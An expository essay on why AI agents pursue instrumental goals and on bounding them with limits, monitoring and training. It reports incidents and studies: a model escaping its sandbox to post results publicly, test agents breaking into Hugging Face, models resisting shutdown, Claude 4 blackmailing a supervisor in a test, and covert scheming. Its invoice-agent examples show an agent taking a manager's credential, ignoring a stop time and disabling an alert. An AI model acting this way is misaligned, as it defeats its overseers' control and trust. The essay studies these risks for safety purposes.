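# Limits, monitoring and organisational safeguards for AI systems that pursue instrumental goals

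## What instrumental behaviour is and what it means to bound it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using software tools. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do some of their accounting. Wider access, more resources and more time before anyone stops the work tend to help with any task. When an agent pursues one of these because it helps with something else, it is pursuing an instrumental goal. Instrumental behaviour is what the agent does in pursuit of that goal, such as using an account that its task does not call for.

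Bounding instrumental behaviour means expecting some of it and keeping its effects small. The agent's operators restrict what it can access, monitor what it does, and decide in advance who may approve its actions and who may stop it. The main alternative is to build systems in which the behaviour does not arise. Both approaches start from an argument about goals that predates today's agents.

### Final and instrumental goals

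An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. For someone saving up to buy a house, the savings are instrumental. (So is the house, probably, but the chain has to end somewhere.)

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Such systems would model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

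In a March 2008 talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that plays chess. Once someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very low against its goal. A capable planner will avoid such actions even if nobody programmed it to survive. The same reasoning leads it to seek resources, since space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. Omohundro held that the argument works for both neural networks and theorem provers, because it assumes only that the system picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

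The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into what he termed the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that is still running later can still act for its goal later.
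- Goal-content integrity: an agent whose final goals have changed will no longer work for the present ones.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information improve decisions.
- Technological perfection: better methods turn the same inputs into more of the desired result.
- Resource acquisition: most plans go further with more to spend.

For an agent working in a company's computer systems, a shorter list is more practical: self-preservation (meaning only continued operation), resources, access, and keeping options open. Omohundro and Bostrom do not list access separately, but inside a company's systems, accounts and permissions are the resources that matter. Keeping options open means preserving the agent's freedom to act, for instance by removing a check that would limit its next steps.

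The conditions Bostrom attached to the thesis matter for safeguards. The argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, so it depends on the agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its choices. Resources have to be worth the effort of acquiring them, and an agent with no easy way to get more may have no reason to try. A modest goal may not stop an agent from acquiring resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there really are 32, and acquire resources for further checks, as long as checking had no downside for it and it had no better action available. He also warned that even where the thesis holds, only the instrumental goals are predictable, and an agent may pursue them in ways nobody thought of.

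A system can pursue instrumental goals without feeling anything. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, although filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals. "Instrumental behaviour" therefore describes what a system does, without implying experience or malice.

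Real cases can still be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work autonomously for very long periods. Staff gave it a task from a public benchmark and told it to post its results only on an internal messaging channel. The benchmark's instructions told participants to post results on a public code site, and the model did that. OpenAI had relied on a sandbox, a computing environment separated from other systems so that actions inside it should not affect them, but it failed to contain the model. Earlier models had given up at this point. The company quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. The episode can be described as disobedience or as obedience to the wrong instruction, but the model's conduct is the same in both descriptions. It gained outside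 access because its task seemed to need it.

### The parts of an agent

A manufacturer's accounts department might use an agent to read supplier invoices, check them against orders and pay them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of such an agent. The central part is a language model, which does the reasoning. Written instructions set the task and the rules, such as paying only invoices that match an order. Memory keeps information from earlier work, such as which supplier tends to send the same bill twice. The model plans a series of steps and carries them out with separate tools for opening mail, looking up orders and sending payments. Protocols are the standard formats in which the agent exchanges messages with its tools and with other agents.

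In the May 2026 version, IMDA added two parts to the agent: controls (access restrictions, automatic guardrails, human approvals), and logging and monitoring. Because these count as parts of the agent, if the manufacturer raises the limit on the payment tool without changing the model, it is running a different agent.

IMDA then separates two properties. The action space is the set of actions an agent is able to take, fixed by its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, without human approval, and it depends on the instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent. The same grid for invoices might look like this:

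| | Small action space | Large action space |
|---|---|---|
| Little autonomy | Lists incoming invoices and opens one only after a clerk agrees; cannot pay | Can pay any supplier and edit supplier records, but a clerk approves each step |
| Much autonomy | Reads all invoices and orders in whatever sequence it chooses and flags mismatches; cannot pay | Pays any supplier and edits records without asking |

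Some arrangements fall between the rows. A clerk might approve every payment, only payments above a set amount, or none, with an audit afterwards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) combines the two properties in its glossary, which defines an agent as an AI that works "with little to no human oversight". Under that definition, an invoice agent that needs a clerk's approval for each payment would hardly count as an agent. Separating the properties helps because they affect risk differently. IMDA lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine how bad a failure would be, and autonomy among those that determine how likely a failure is. It lists access to external systems under both.

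An agent's action space includes everything it is able to do, whether or not people know it can. Suppose a finance manager has left a credential, the digital key to an account, in a folder that the invoice agent can read. The agent's action space then includes payments up to the manager's limit, even if everyone in the department believes the agent's limit is lower.

### Developers, deployers and internal use

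The developer is the organisation that builds a model, and the deployer is the one that uses it. In the example, an AI company is the developer and the manufacturer is the deployer. There are often other firms between them, such as a software house that turns the model into an invoicing product. IMDA notes that one organisation may hold several of these roles.

An AI company that uses its own model for its own business is both developer and deployer. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading AI companies acknowledge having tens of thousands of agents at work internally at any given time. Internal use also tends to come first. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI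 Act*, points out that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Internal use often comes with fewer restrictions as well. Kwon and Casper mention models that comply with any request, and permissions to change experimental code or start training runs, which no outside customer would get.

Laws differ on whether a company's internal use of a model counts as deployment. According to Kwon and Casper (January 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most capable models, define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and cover internal use in separate provisions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, identifies several legal frameworks under which a company's own use already counts as deployment. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers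 internal deployment. For the purpose of safeguards, reliance is a better guide than statutory wording, so an organisation that depends on an agent's output for its work has deployed that agent.

Training, testing and deployment are different activities. Suppose the AI company trains its model by adjusting it on practice invoices. It then tests the model by having it process invented invoices with planted errors, to see what it does. Internal deployment begins when the company's own accounts department starts paying real bills with the model, and selling the model to the manufacturer is external deployment.

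An agent in a training run or a test still has tools, though, and can do damage outside if its containment fails. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, written after that incident, acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and described work to strengthen monitoring and containment at all stages of training. So limits similar to those on deployed agents also apply during training and testing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* attributes that year's incidents to internal deployment, using the term broadly enough to include tests.

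The boundary is also unclear in practice. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can pass from experimental use to everyday reliance without a single moment of deployment. OpenAI used the word "deployment" for the limited internal use of its long-running model, which it paused after the unwanted behaviour and later restored with new safeguards. But one of the failures it described from that period, the benchmark episode, happened in an internal evaluation.

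### Three things the invoice agent might do

In the first case, an agent's payment is blocked. The invoice for 14,000 euros matches its order, but the agent's credential allows payments only up to 10,000. The agent uses the manager's credential from the shared folder, and the payment goes through. In terms of instrumental goals, the agent has gained access. The supplier is happy and the books balance, and the only harm so far is that the limit no longer restricts what the agent can pay.

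In the second case, the department has set the agent to stop at six in the evening so that staff can reconcile the day's payments before any more go out. At six, forty invoices remain, and the agent carries on. Continuing to operate because work is unfinished is a mild form of self-preservation. The agent's incentive to do this depends on its planning horizon. If it considers only the current invoice, it loses almost nothing by stopping at six, but if it is also considering an end-of-month target, each early stop loses some progress towards that target.

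In the third case, an alert holds up the queue whenever two invoices look like duplicates. Most of these alerts are false. The agent has permission to change settings in the accounting software, so it switches the alert off and then processes far more invoices. It has preserved its freedom to act by removing something that interrupted it. This is arguably the worst of the three cases, because the people in charge lose a source of information and may not notice.

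A clerk in a hurry might do all of these things. They are also what IMDA calls unauthorised actions, which fall outside an agent's permitted scope or authority, but instrumental behaviour and unauthorised actions only partly overlap. An agent that misreads a rule and pays without the required approval has acted without authority, but has gained nothing for its task. An agent can also pursue access legitimately, by requesting a higher payment limit through the proper form, which a manager can refuse.

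### Limits, monitoring and organisational structure

Limits are set before an agent acts, and they restrict what it can do and how much it can do on its own. The basic rule is least privilege, which means a user or program gets only the access its current task needs. Under that rule, the invoice agent could not open the shared folder or change the alert settings. A sandbox applies the same kind of limit to a whole environment.

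Monitoring means recording and examining an agent's actions, during or after its work, so that people can intervene. A monitor could flag the use of a manager's credential at an odd hour, or payments made after six. The monitor's value depends on how soon somebody reads the flag and whether that person can still stop the payment.

Organisational structure determines who may grant the agent access, who approves its larger payments, who can switch it off, and whether those people answer to someone whose bonus depends on the number of invoices paid. The companion report on agent risk in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes principles relevant to all three kinds of safeguard, such as least privilege, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight.

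Organisations usually combine these safeguards. Defence in depth means using several in series, so that one failure alone does not cause harm. It works to the extent that the safeguards fail separately. If one administrator account controls the payment limit, the log and the off switch, anyone or anything that gains access to it can disable all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, can reveal such weaknesses before they cause harm. If the manager's credential had expired the day before, the agent's attempt to use it would have failed but would still have been worth investigating. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the manufacturer might try to show that, whatever the agent attempts, it cannot pay out more than a tolerable sum before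 a clerk notices.

People disagree about whether to focus on bounding instrumental behaviour. Advocates argue that any system with goals will have instrumental goals, and that organisations should manage these as they manage other hazards. Opponents want developers to remove the behaviour at its source through training and design. This is alignment, which the *Singapore Consensus* glossary describes as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values.

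In his 2008 talk, Omohundro doubted that barriers would stop an intelligent system from improving itself, because he expected it to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. He advised accepting the tendency to self-improvement and taking great care over the system's goals. Bostrom had a related worry that an agent may cooperate because cooperation is currently the best way to achieve its goals, then stop when its situation changes. Limits and monitoring can produce this kind of conditional cooperation.

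Both men had in mind systems far more capable than an invoice agent, and their pessimism may not apply to one that a well-kept permission list would stop. A developer who claims to have trained the behaviour out has to show that it stays out in situations no test covered. OpenAI conceded that the conditions of its evaluations "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. It trained its long-running model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and also added a monitor that can pause the work. Few people on either side would object to combining training with monitoring, but they disagree about which one an organisation should still be able to rely on when the other fails.

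## The case for managing instrumental goals

People who build safeguards around an agent assume that training won't remove all instrumental behaviour. Willem Fourie's *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025) offers a philosophical reason to expect this. Fourie notes that AI researchers expect instrumental goals, and so work on making systems easy to interrupt, but also hope to eliminate them. He thinks this tension persists because nobody has settled what kind of thing an instrumental goal is, and he looks for an answer in Aristotle.

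### Imposed ends and hypothetical necessity

Aristotle separated things that exist by nature from things that people make. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, while a bed has no such inner source of change. The bed's purpose comes from the people who build and use it, and if it catches fire, it burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie classes AI systems as made things, like the bed, because their ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment. When he writes that a system "pursues" something, he is describing how it functions.

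AI systems are more complicated than beds because they consist of artefacts inside artefacts. Hardware supports computing infrastructure, which supports a trained model, which supports a service inside an institution, and people can impose a different end at each level. The developer of the invoice agent may have trained its model to finish tasks, while the manufacturer wants every bill paid by the end of the month and the clerk mainly wants to avoid duplicates. These ends overlap but can conflict.

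Fourie relies mainly on what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning what must be true for a certain end to be achieved. If someone wants to build a house, they need bricks and beams in a suitable arrangement. A bed has to be stable and roughly level, although nothing about wood requires that. Fourie argues that, in the same way, an AI system's end, time span and environment make certain means necessary, even if no designer listed them. In his example, training rewards planning far ahead and the system then works where resources are scarce, so acquiring resources can become necessary even though nobody set it as a goal.

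For the invoice agent, the end is to pay every invoice that matches an order, the time span is a month, and the environment includes an invoice above the agent's payment limit. The agent therefore needs authority it does not have. Hypothetical necessity explains why the agent needs more access, but not why it would take a credential from a shared folder instead of asking a manager, who could raise the limit or pay the invoice herself.

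Other instrumental behaviour arises by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market and happens to meet someone who owes him money and repays him. Both had reasons to be there, but neither had planned the meeting. Fourie argues that in AI systems, the training data, a user's request, the infrastructure and the place of deployment can combine in ways that no designer foresaw. Two systems that different people deployed separately can also interact. The credential in the folder fits this description. The manager left it there for convenience, somebody else gave the agent access to the folder because it held invoices, and nobody thought about the two decisions together.

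Fourie concludes that developers cannot remove either kind of behaviour as they would remove a software bug. The structural kind follows from the system's goal, time span and environment, and will return as long as those stay the same. The accidental kind will keep appearing because nobody can anticipate every combination. Any complex system that works towards goals will therefore show some instrumental behaviour, and the job is to keep it within acceptable bounds.

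### From the argument to limits

Fourie draws three implications, the most general of which is that organisations should manage instrumental goals as standing tendencies. To do this, they should shape the system's ends, constraints and surroundings so that whatever it needs to do stays compatible with safety and human oversight. He adds that this does not mean accepting harmful behaviour.

He also wants people to distinguish structural tendencies from accidental ones. This seems useful in practice, because a deployer can often predict a structural tendency by asking what the task requires that the agent lacks. The deployer can then set a limit before work starts. Accidental combinations are harder to predict, so monitoring has to catch more of them.

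The third and most concrete implication is that organisations should define the agent's action space, and narrow it where necessary, so that the strategies that work are also acceptable. In the short term, Fourie suggests, they might also shorten the agent's planning horizon, which would reduce its need for resources and self-preservation.

Some arithmetic shows how a shorter horizon could do this. Suppose an agent can double its speed by spending ten minutes acquiring more computing power. Work that would take T minutes at the old speed then takes 10 + T/2 minutes in total, which is less than T only when T is more than 20. The same threshold applies if the agent has to stop after T minutes and wants to get as much done as possible. The table measures work in minutes at the original speed.

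| Minutes until the stop | Work done without the detour | Work done with the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 |

An agent that considers only the next fifteen minutes has no reason to seek the extra computing power, even if nobody has forbidden it.

The right time limit depends on the resource, though. If a detour takes d minutes and multiplies the agent's speed by k, it saves time when more than dk/(k − 1) minutes of work remain. If the extra computing power made the agent ten times faster, the threshold would fall from 20 minutes to about 11, and a fifteen-minute limit would no longer be short enough. If the agent could double its speed after a two-minute detour, the threshold would be four minutes. So the two limits Fourie proposes depend on each other. The harder it is for an agent to get resources, the longer the horizon its deployer can allow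 it.

A timer may not be enough either, because the incentive depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If it works in fifteen-minute sessions on a month-long task and keeps the extra computing power between sessions, the detour to acquire that power is worthwhile again. Short horizons also remove the reason for useful work whose benefits come later, such as tidying up supplier records, and companies increasingly want agents for long jobs, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

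### Two doors

Fourie's argument starts from a known goal, but a mathematical result by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) applies even when nobody knows what the agent's goal will be. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that in many environments, keeping options open is the best strategy for most possible goals.

A toy case illustrates the main idea. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one final outcome, and the right door leads to three, from which the agent can choose once it is inside. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for the agent's goal, the right door is the correct choice three times in four.

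The proof swaps the values of outcomes. If a goal favours the left door, exchanging the value of the left outcome with the value of one on the right produces a goal that favours the right door. Every goal that favours the left door therefore has a counterpart that favours the right, so at least as many goals favour the right door as the left. Turner and colleagues worked with Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of situations, actions that lead from one situation to another with fixed probabilities, and a reward function that scores each situation. They defined power, roughly, as how well an agent can do from a given situation, averaged over many reward functions. If each outcome's score is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has gone through the left door can expect a score of 1/2. An agent that has gone through the right door can pick the best of three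 outcomes, so it can expect 3/4.

An agent that is shut down stays off and can reach no other situation. In the video game Pac-Man, death likewise leaves the player in a single "game over" situation, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Turner and colleagues showed that for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will avoid immediate death, although most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

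The preference for the right door depends on looking ahead. If the agent considers only the next situation, and the scores of all situations are random in the same way, both doors are equally likely to be best. This partly supports Fourie's point about planning horizons, but in a case like this the door with more options regains its advantage as soon as the agent gives later rewards any weight. Walking through the right door takes no extra time, whereas the detour for computing power took ten minutes. A short horizon can remove the reason for a long detour, but it does much less to prevent the agent from gaining access that requires no detour, such as a credential in an open folder. In those cases the deployer has to limit the action space.

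Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems apply to agents that choose perfectly in finite models, while trained systems rarely choose perfectly and usually see only part of their environment. They expected the main conclusions to generalise but had not proved it. They also acknowledged that designers try to pick good reward functions, so a count of all possible functions may not describe the ones people use.

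The theory itself also allows cases in which gaining more power is usually not the best choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a small example in which one action leads to a situation with power 3/4 and another to one with power 2/3. The first action is the best choice only a third of the time. This is possible because power measures how well the agent could do on average, and an action with a higher average can still be the best choice less often.

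### Objections from philosophy

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test Bostrom's convergence thesis. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices it would be more likely to make than chance alone would predict. He found that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better reasoning.

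The bias towards more choices is consistent with the two-doors example. In one of Gallow's games, Sia can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With five prizes, the first is the best only one time in five, so Sia will usually wait. But a bias towards more choices does not always favour survival. In another game, a safe option ends the game, while a round of Russian roulette offers the same choice again if Sia survives. If Sia has random desires and picks a complete plan at the start, it will usually play roulette, because more of the possible plans begin that way.

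Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he is not trying to get it because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. The reasoning is the same as in the horizon calculation, but without numbers. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone choosing a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to pick it.

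In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only compared with an alternative, by making success more likely than the alternative would. Suppose a job applicant will get the post by writing to the head of department or the dean, but not by writing to the university's president. Writing to the head of department promotes the goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean. The claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until someone names the alternative, and Sharadin concludes that convergence arguments give no reason to be scared.

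Although he does not discuss it, his point implies that a deployer can weaken the incentive for unauthorised access by making authorised access quick. Taking the manager's credential is better for the invoice agent than giving up on the invoice, but it may be no better than sending a request that the manager answers within minutes.

Two more papers question particular steps in the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow had found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on may serve one of them but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Predicting what the agent will do therefore requires knowing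 all of its goals and how much weight it gives each one.

Gallow, Sharadin and Thorstad were mainly arguing against the idea that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe by default. A much weaker claim is enough to justify limits and monitoring, namely that AI systems frequently tend to pursue instrumental goals. If a company's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day and use access they should not have in one task out of a thousand, the company has ten cases a day to deal with, whether or not any of them was necessary in Aristotle's sense.

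This reply weakens Fourie's argument, however. He thought the behaviour was necessary and therefore that nobody could remove it. If the argument rests instead on how often the behaviour occurs, somebody has to measure its frequency, and training might reduce it.

### What the shutdown experiments found

The best-known measurements test whether models resist being shut down. In experiments from 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which each model requested one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still went on to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

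In those runs, the models had instructions to finish a task that the shutdown would interrupt, but no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they specified that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished. When they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction, it still resisted in 2% of runs.

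Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models had misunderstood what people wanted from them. They added an explanation to the strengthened instruction, telling three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so that the operators could wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. This is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive, because a system that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist after hearing this.

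The results fit better with models that were trying to finish the task and had received conflicting instructions. This only partly reassures an operator, because an agent that misreads an instruction can still fail to stop, and Bostrom's argument for self-preservation does not depend on a wish to survive. The experiments suggest an easy precaution, which is to tell agents clearly that a stop order comes before their task. Even so, an operator would want a backup for a stop order that fails in 2% of cases.

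In a test that attracted more public attention, Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model access to fictional emails. They implied that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can resort to blackmail in a constructed situation, but it gives little evidence of how often that would happen in an ordinary office, where emails rarely contain such useful material for blackmail.

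Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but gives four reasons not to infer that future systems would do so when the result would be a catastrophe. The maths problems involved no significant harm, and they were a single task in a single study. One model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance that remained after an instruction to comply, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in the DeepMind tests. These are good reasons for caution about predicting catastrophe, and the rates also come from 2025 models. Still, three models resisted at rates near 90% when nobody had told them that stopping took priority, which is reasonable evidence for the more modest claim that agents sometimes keep working when someone wants them to stop. Neither the maths test nor the blackmail test measured whether models seek resources or wider access.

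### What Fourie's argument leaves unproved

Fourie presents a conceptual argument and describes the empirical evidence on instrumental goals as limited. He does not test any safeguard, so he does not show whether a narrower action space or a shorter horizon would keep a real agent within bounds, or how much work would be lost with either.

Fourie also does not show that training cannot reduce the tendencies. Hypothetical necessity depends on the end, so a different end makes different means necessary. If developers train an agent to pay invoices using only the access it has been given, taking the manager's credential no longer achieves the end. His own position allows for such training, since he includes shaping ends among the tasks of governance and lists training as one way people impose them.

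His comparison with software bugs also proves less than it seems to. Nobody can foresee every bug in a large program, but programmers still remove a great many. The unpredictability of accidental combinations shows that some will remain, but not how many.

The mathematics is also inconclusive. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) extended the work of Turner and colleagues to trained agents, assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad objects that this assumption leaves out what training teaches. Someone who has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. Language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly, so counting possible goals is a poor guide to what a trained model will do.

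Comparing the effects of different training methods would give better evidence. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) partly addresses this by examining whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. If the training method changes how often the behaviour occurs, developers have some control over it. Fourie could still be right that the rate never reaches zero, but a manufacturer would need very different safeguards for an agent that misuses access once in a thousand tasks than for one that does so once in a million.

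## The case for removing the behaviour at its source

If training can make an agent misuse its access less often, a developer can reduce the problem before any deployer has to contain it. Safety engineers have long ranked removing a hazard above guarding against it, which supports starting with training.

### How safety engineers rank their options

*Hierarchy of Controls*, workplace guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ranks five kinds of measure by how well they generally work. Elimination comes first, because nobody can be exposed to a hazard that no longer exists. The top three work without much human effort, while the bottom two depend on daily effort from workers and supervisors. The last column of this table loosely extends the ranking to the invoice agent.

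| Measure | In a print shop | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the toxic chemical | Pay the bills without an agent |
| Substitution | Use plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink | Use software that suggests payments but cannot make them |
| Engineering controls | Install ventilation | Build a payment tool that refuses anything above 10,000 euros |
| Administrative controls | Limit who may enter the press room | Require a clerk to approve large payments |
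| Protective equipment | Wear respirators | Arrange with the bank to recall wrong payments |

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, of the British company ICI, applied similar thinking to whole plants. In a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", prompted by an explosion at Flixborough in England three years earlier, he urged designers to eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures. A plant that holds very little of a dangerous chemical needs less protection, because even a total leak would do little harm. Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design. Its methods include using less of a hazardous material, replacing it, simplifying the process, and handling the material in a less dangerous form, as Alfred Nobel did in 1867 when he made dynamite by absorbing nitroglycerine into an inert carrier.

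Training an agent to behave better doesn't clearly belong in any row of the table. It would count as elimination if it removed the tendency completely, but if it only makes the behaviour rarer, it is closer to moderation, which leaves some of the hazard in place, as with dynamite, which can still explode.

Kletz's principle also supports some of the limits that his AI counterparts rank second. The invoice agent could misuse the manager's credential only because it tended to use whatever access helped and the credential was in a shared folder. Deleting the credential would remove that hazard as surely as changing the model would. The CDC also counts engineering controls, such as a hard payment limit, among the more effective measures. So the ranking gives good reason to choose removal over a clerk watching a screen, but much weaker reason to choose training over a payment tool that cannot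 exceed its limit.

Engineers also attach conditions to removal. CDC warns that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process, and that a substitute may bring new risks. Both are easiest at the design stage, which many companies' agents have already passed. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which credits Kletz with the idea of inherently safer design, adds that design is never perfect. Some hazards will appear only in operation, through near misses or accidents, and someone will then have to manage them.

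### Systems that answer questions

The AI proposal closest to substitution comes from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour, and they describe two ways to fail. In goal misspecification, the stated goal allows a reading its author did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a goal that differs from the intended one but produces the same behaviour during training and testing. Suppose the invoice agent had permission to use every credential it came across in training. It could have learned to use only permitted credentials or to use any credential that works, and its training record would look the same.

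One proposal is a Scientist AI, a system trained to explain data instead of pursuing goals. One part, a world model, would generate theories that could account for the observations. Another part would use those theories to answer questions and attach a probability to each answer. If a clerk asked whether two invoices were duplicates, the system might put the chance at 92% and give its reasons. Its training would not reward it based on what the clerk did next.

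A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. A forecast of an election result may change how people vote, and a system rewarded for accuracy could in principle learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. They also want a training objective with a single best solution, so that extra computing power brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. This is a research plan, and whether a large system built this way would stay free of goals is still an open question.

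The plan would make AI systems considerably less useful, though how much less depends on the work. Bengio and colleagues accept that many of the tasks people do would require agency, but they argue that generating hypotheses and designing experiments do not. The loss may be small where the system only has to produce an answer. It is moderate for invoices, since a clerk who takes half a minute to check and pay each one needs three hours and twenty minutes to get through 400 a day. In software engineering, an agent may run a program, read the error, change a line and try again several hundred times in one job. Most of the benefit would disappear if a person had to carry out each step.

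Companies are selling AI systems that take the actions a Scientist AI would leave to people. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that operates desktop software. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's example of high-volume work for the model is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. A deployer with a question-answering system would be tempted to connect its suggestions to a payment tool, and the combined system would then plan and act. Keeping a question-answering system non-agentic therefore requires someone to set and maintain a limit on the actions it can take.

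Bengio and colleagues also propose using a Scientist AI to guard against harmful actions by AI agents. It could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. They present this as a fallback in case society builds very capable agents despite the risks.

### Not building long-term planners

A narrower proposal applies only to agents that plan over long horizons, which have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

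Supporters of a ban argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. To find out whether a very capable agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it a real opportunity, which is dangerous, or a fake one, which the agent may recognise. A good result with a fake opportunity could mean either that the agent is safe or that it noticed the test. A ban avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to measure the tendency.

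A ban requires a way to tell which agents are "sufficiently capable". A threshold set too high would let dangerous agents through, and one set too low would forbid long jobs that an ordinary office agent could do safely. The agents that remained legal would still need limits, since even one with a short planning horizon may take access that is easy to get.

### Training agents to stay within scope

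Most developers want to keep their agents but change what the agents tend to do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a reason to put this work first. He distinguished methods that restrict what a system can do, such as confinement, from methods that shape its goals. He accepted confinement as a supplement while work on goals continues, but thought it could only be temporary, because people will eventually have to rely on a superintelligent system's goals unless they intend to keep it locked up for ever.

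OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports one of the clearest before-and-after comparisons of how far training has succeeded. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on what both call scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Covert actions overlap only partly with instrumental behaviour, since an agent can take extra access openly. But a model that hides what it has done is harder to stop, and avoiding being stopped is an instrumental goal.

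The researchers wrote a short set of principles and trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about them before acting. The principles prohibited covert action and required the models to assume a violation when in doubt, and to refuse and alert people if they could not comply. Different researchers built the tests, which covered 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

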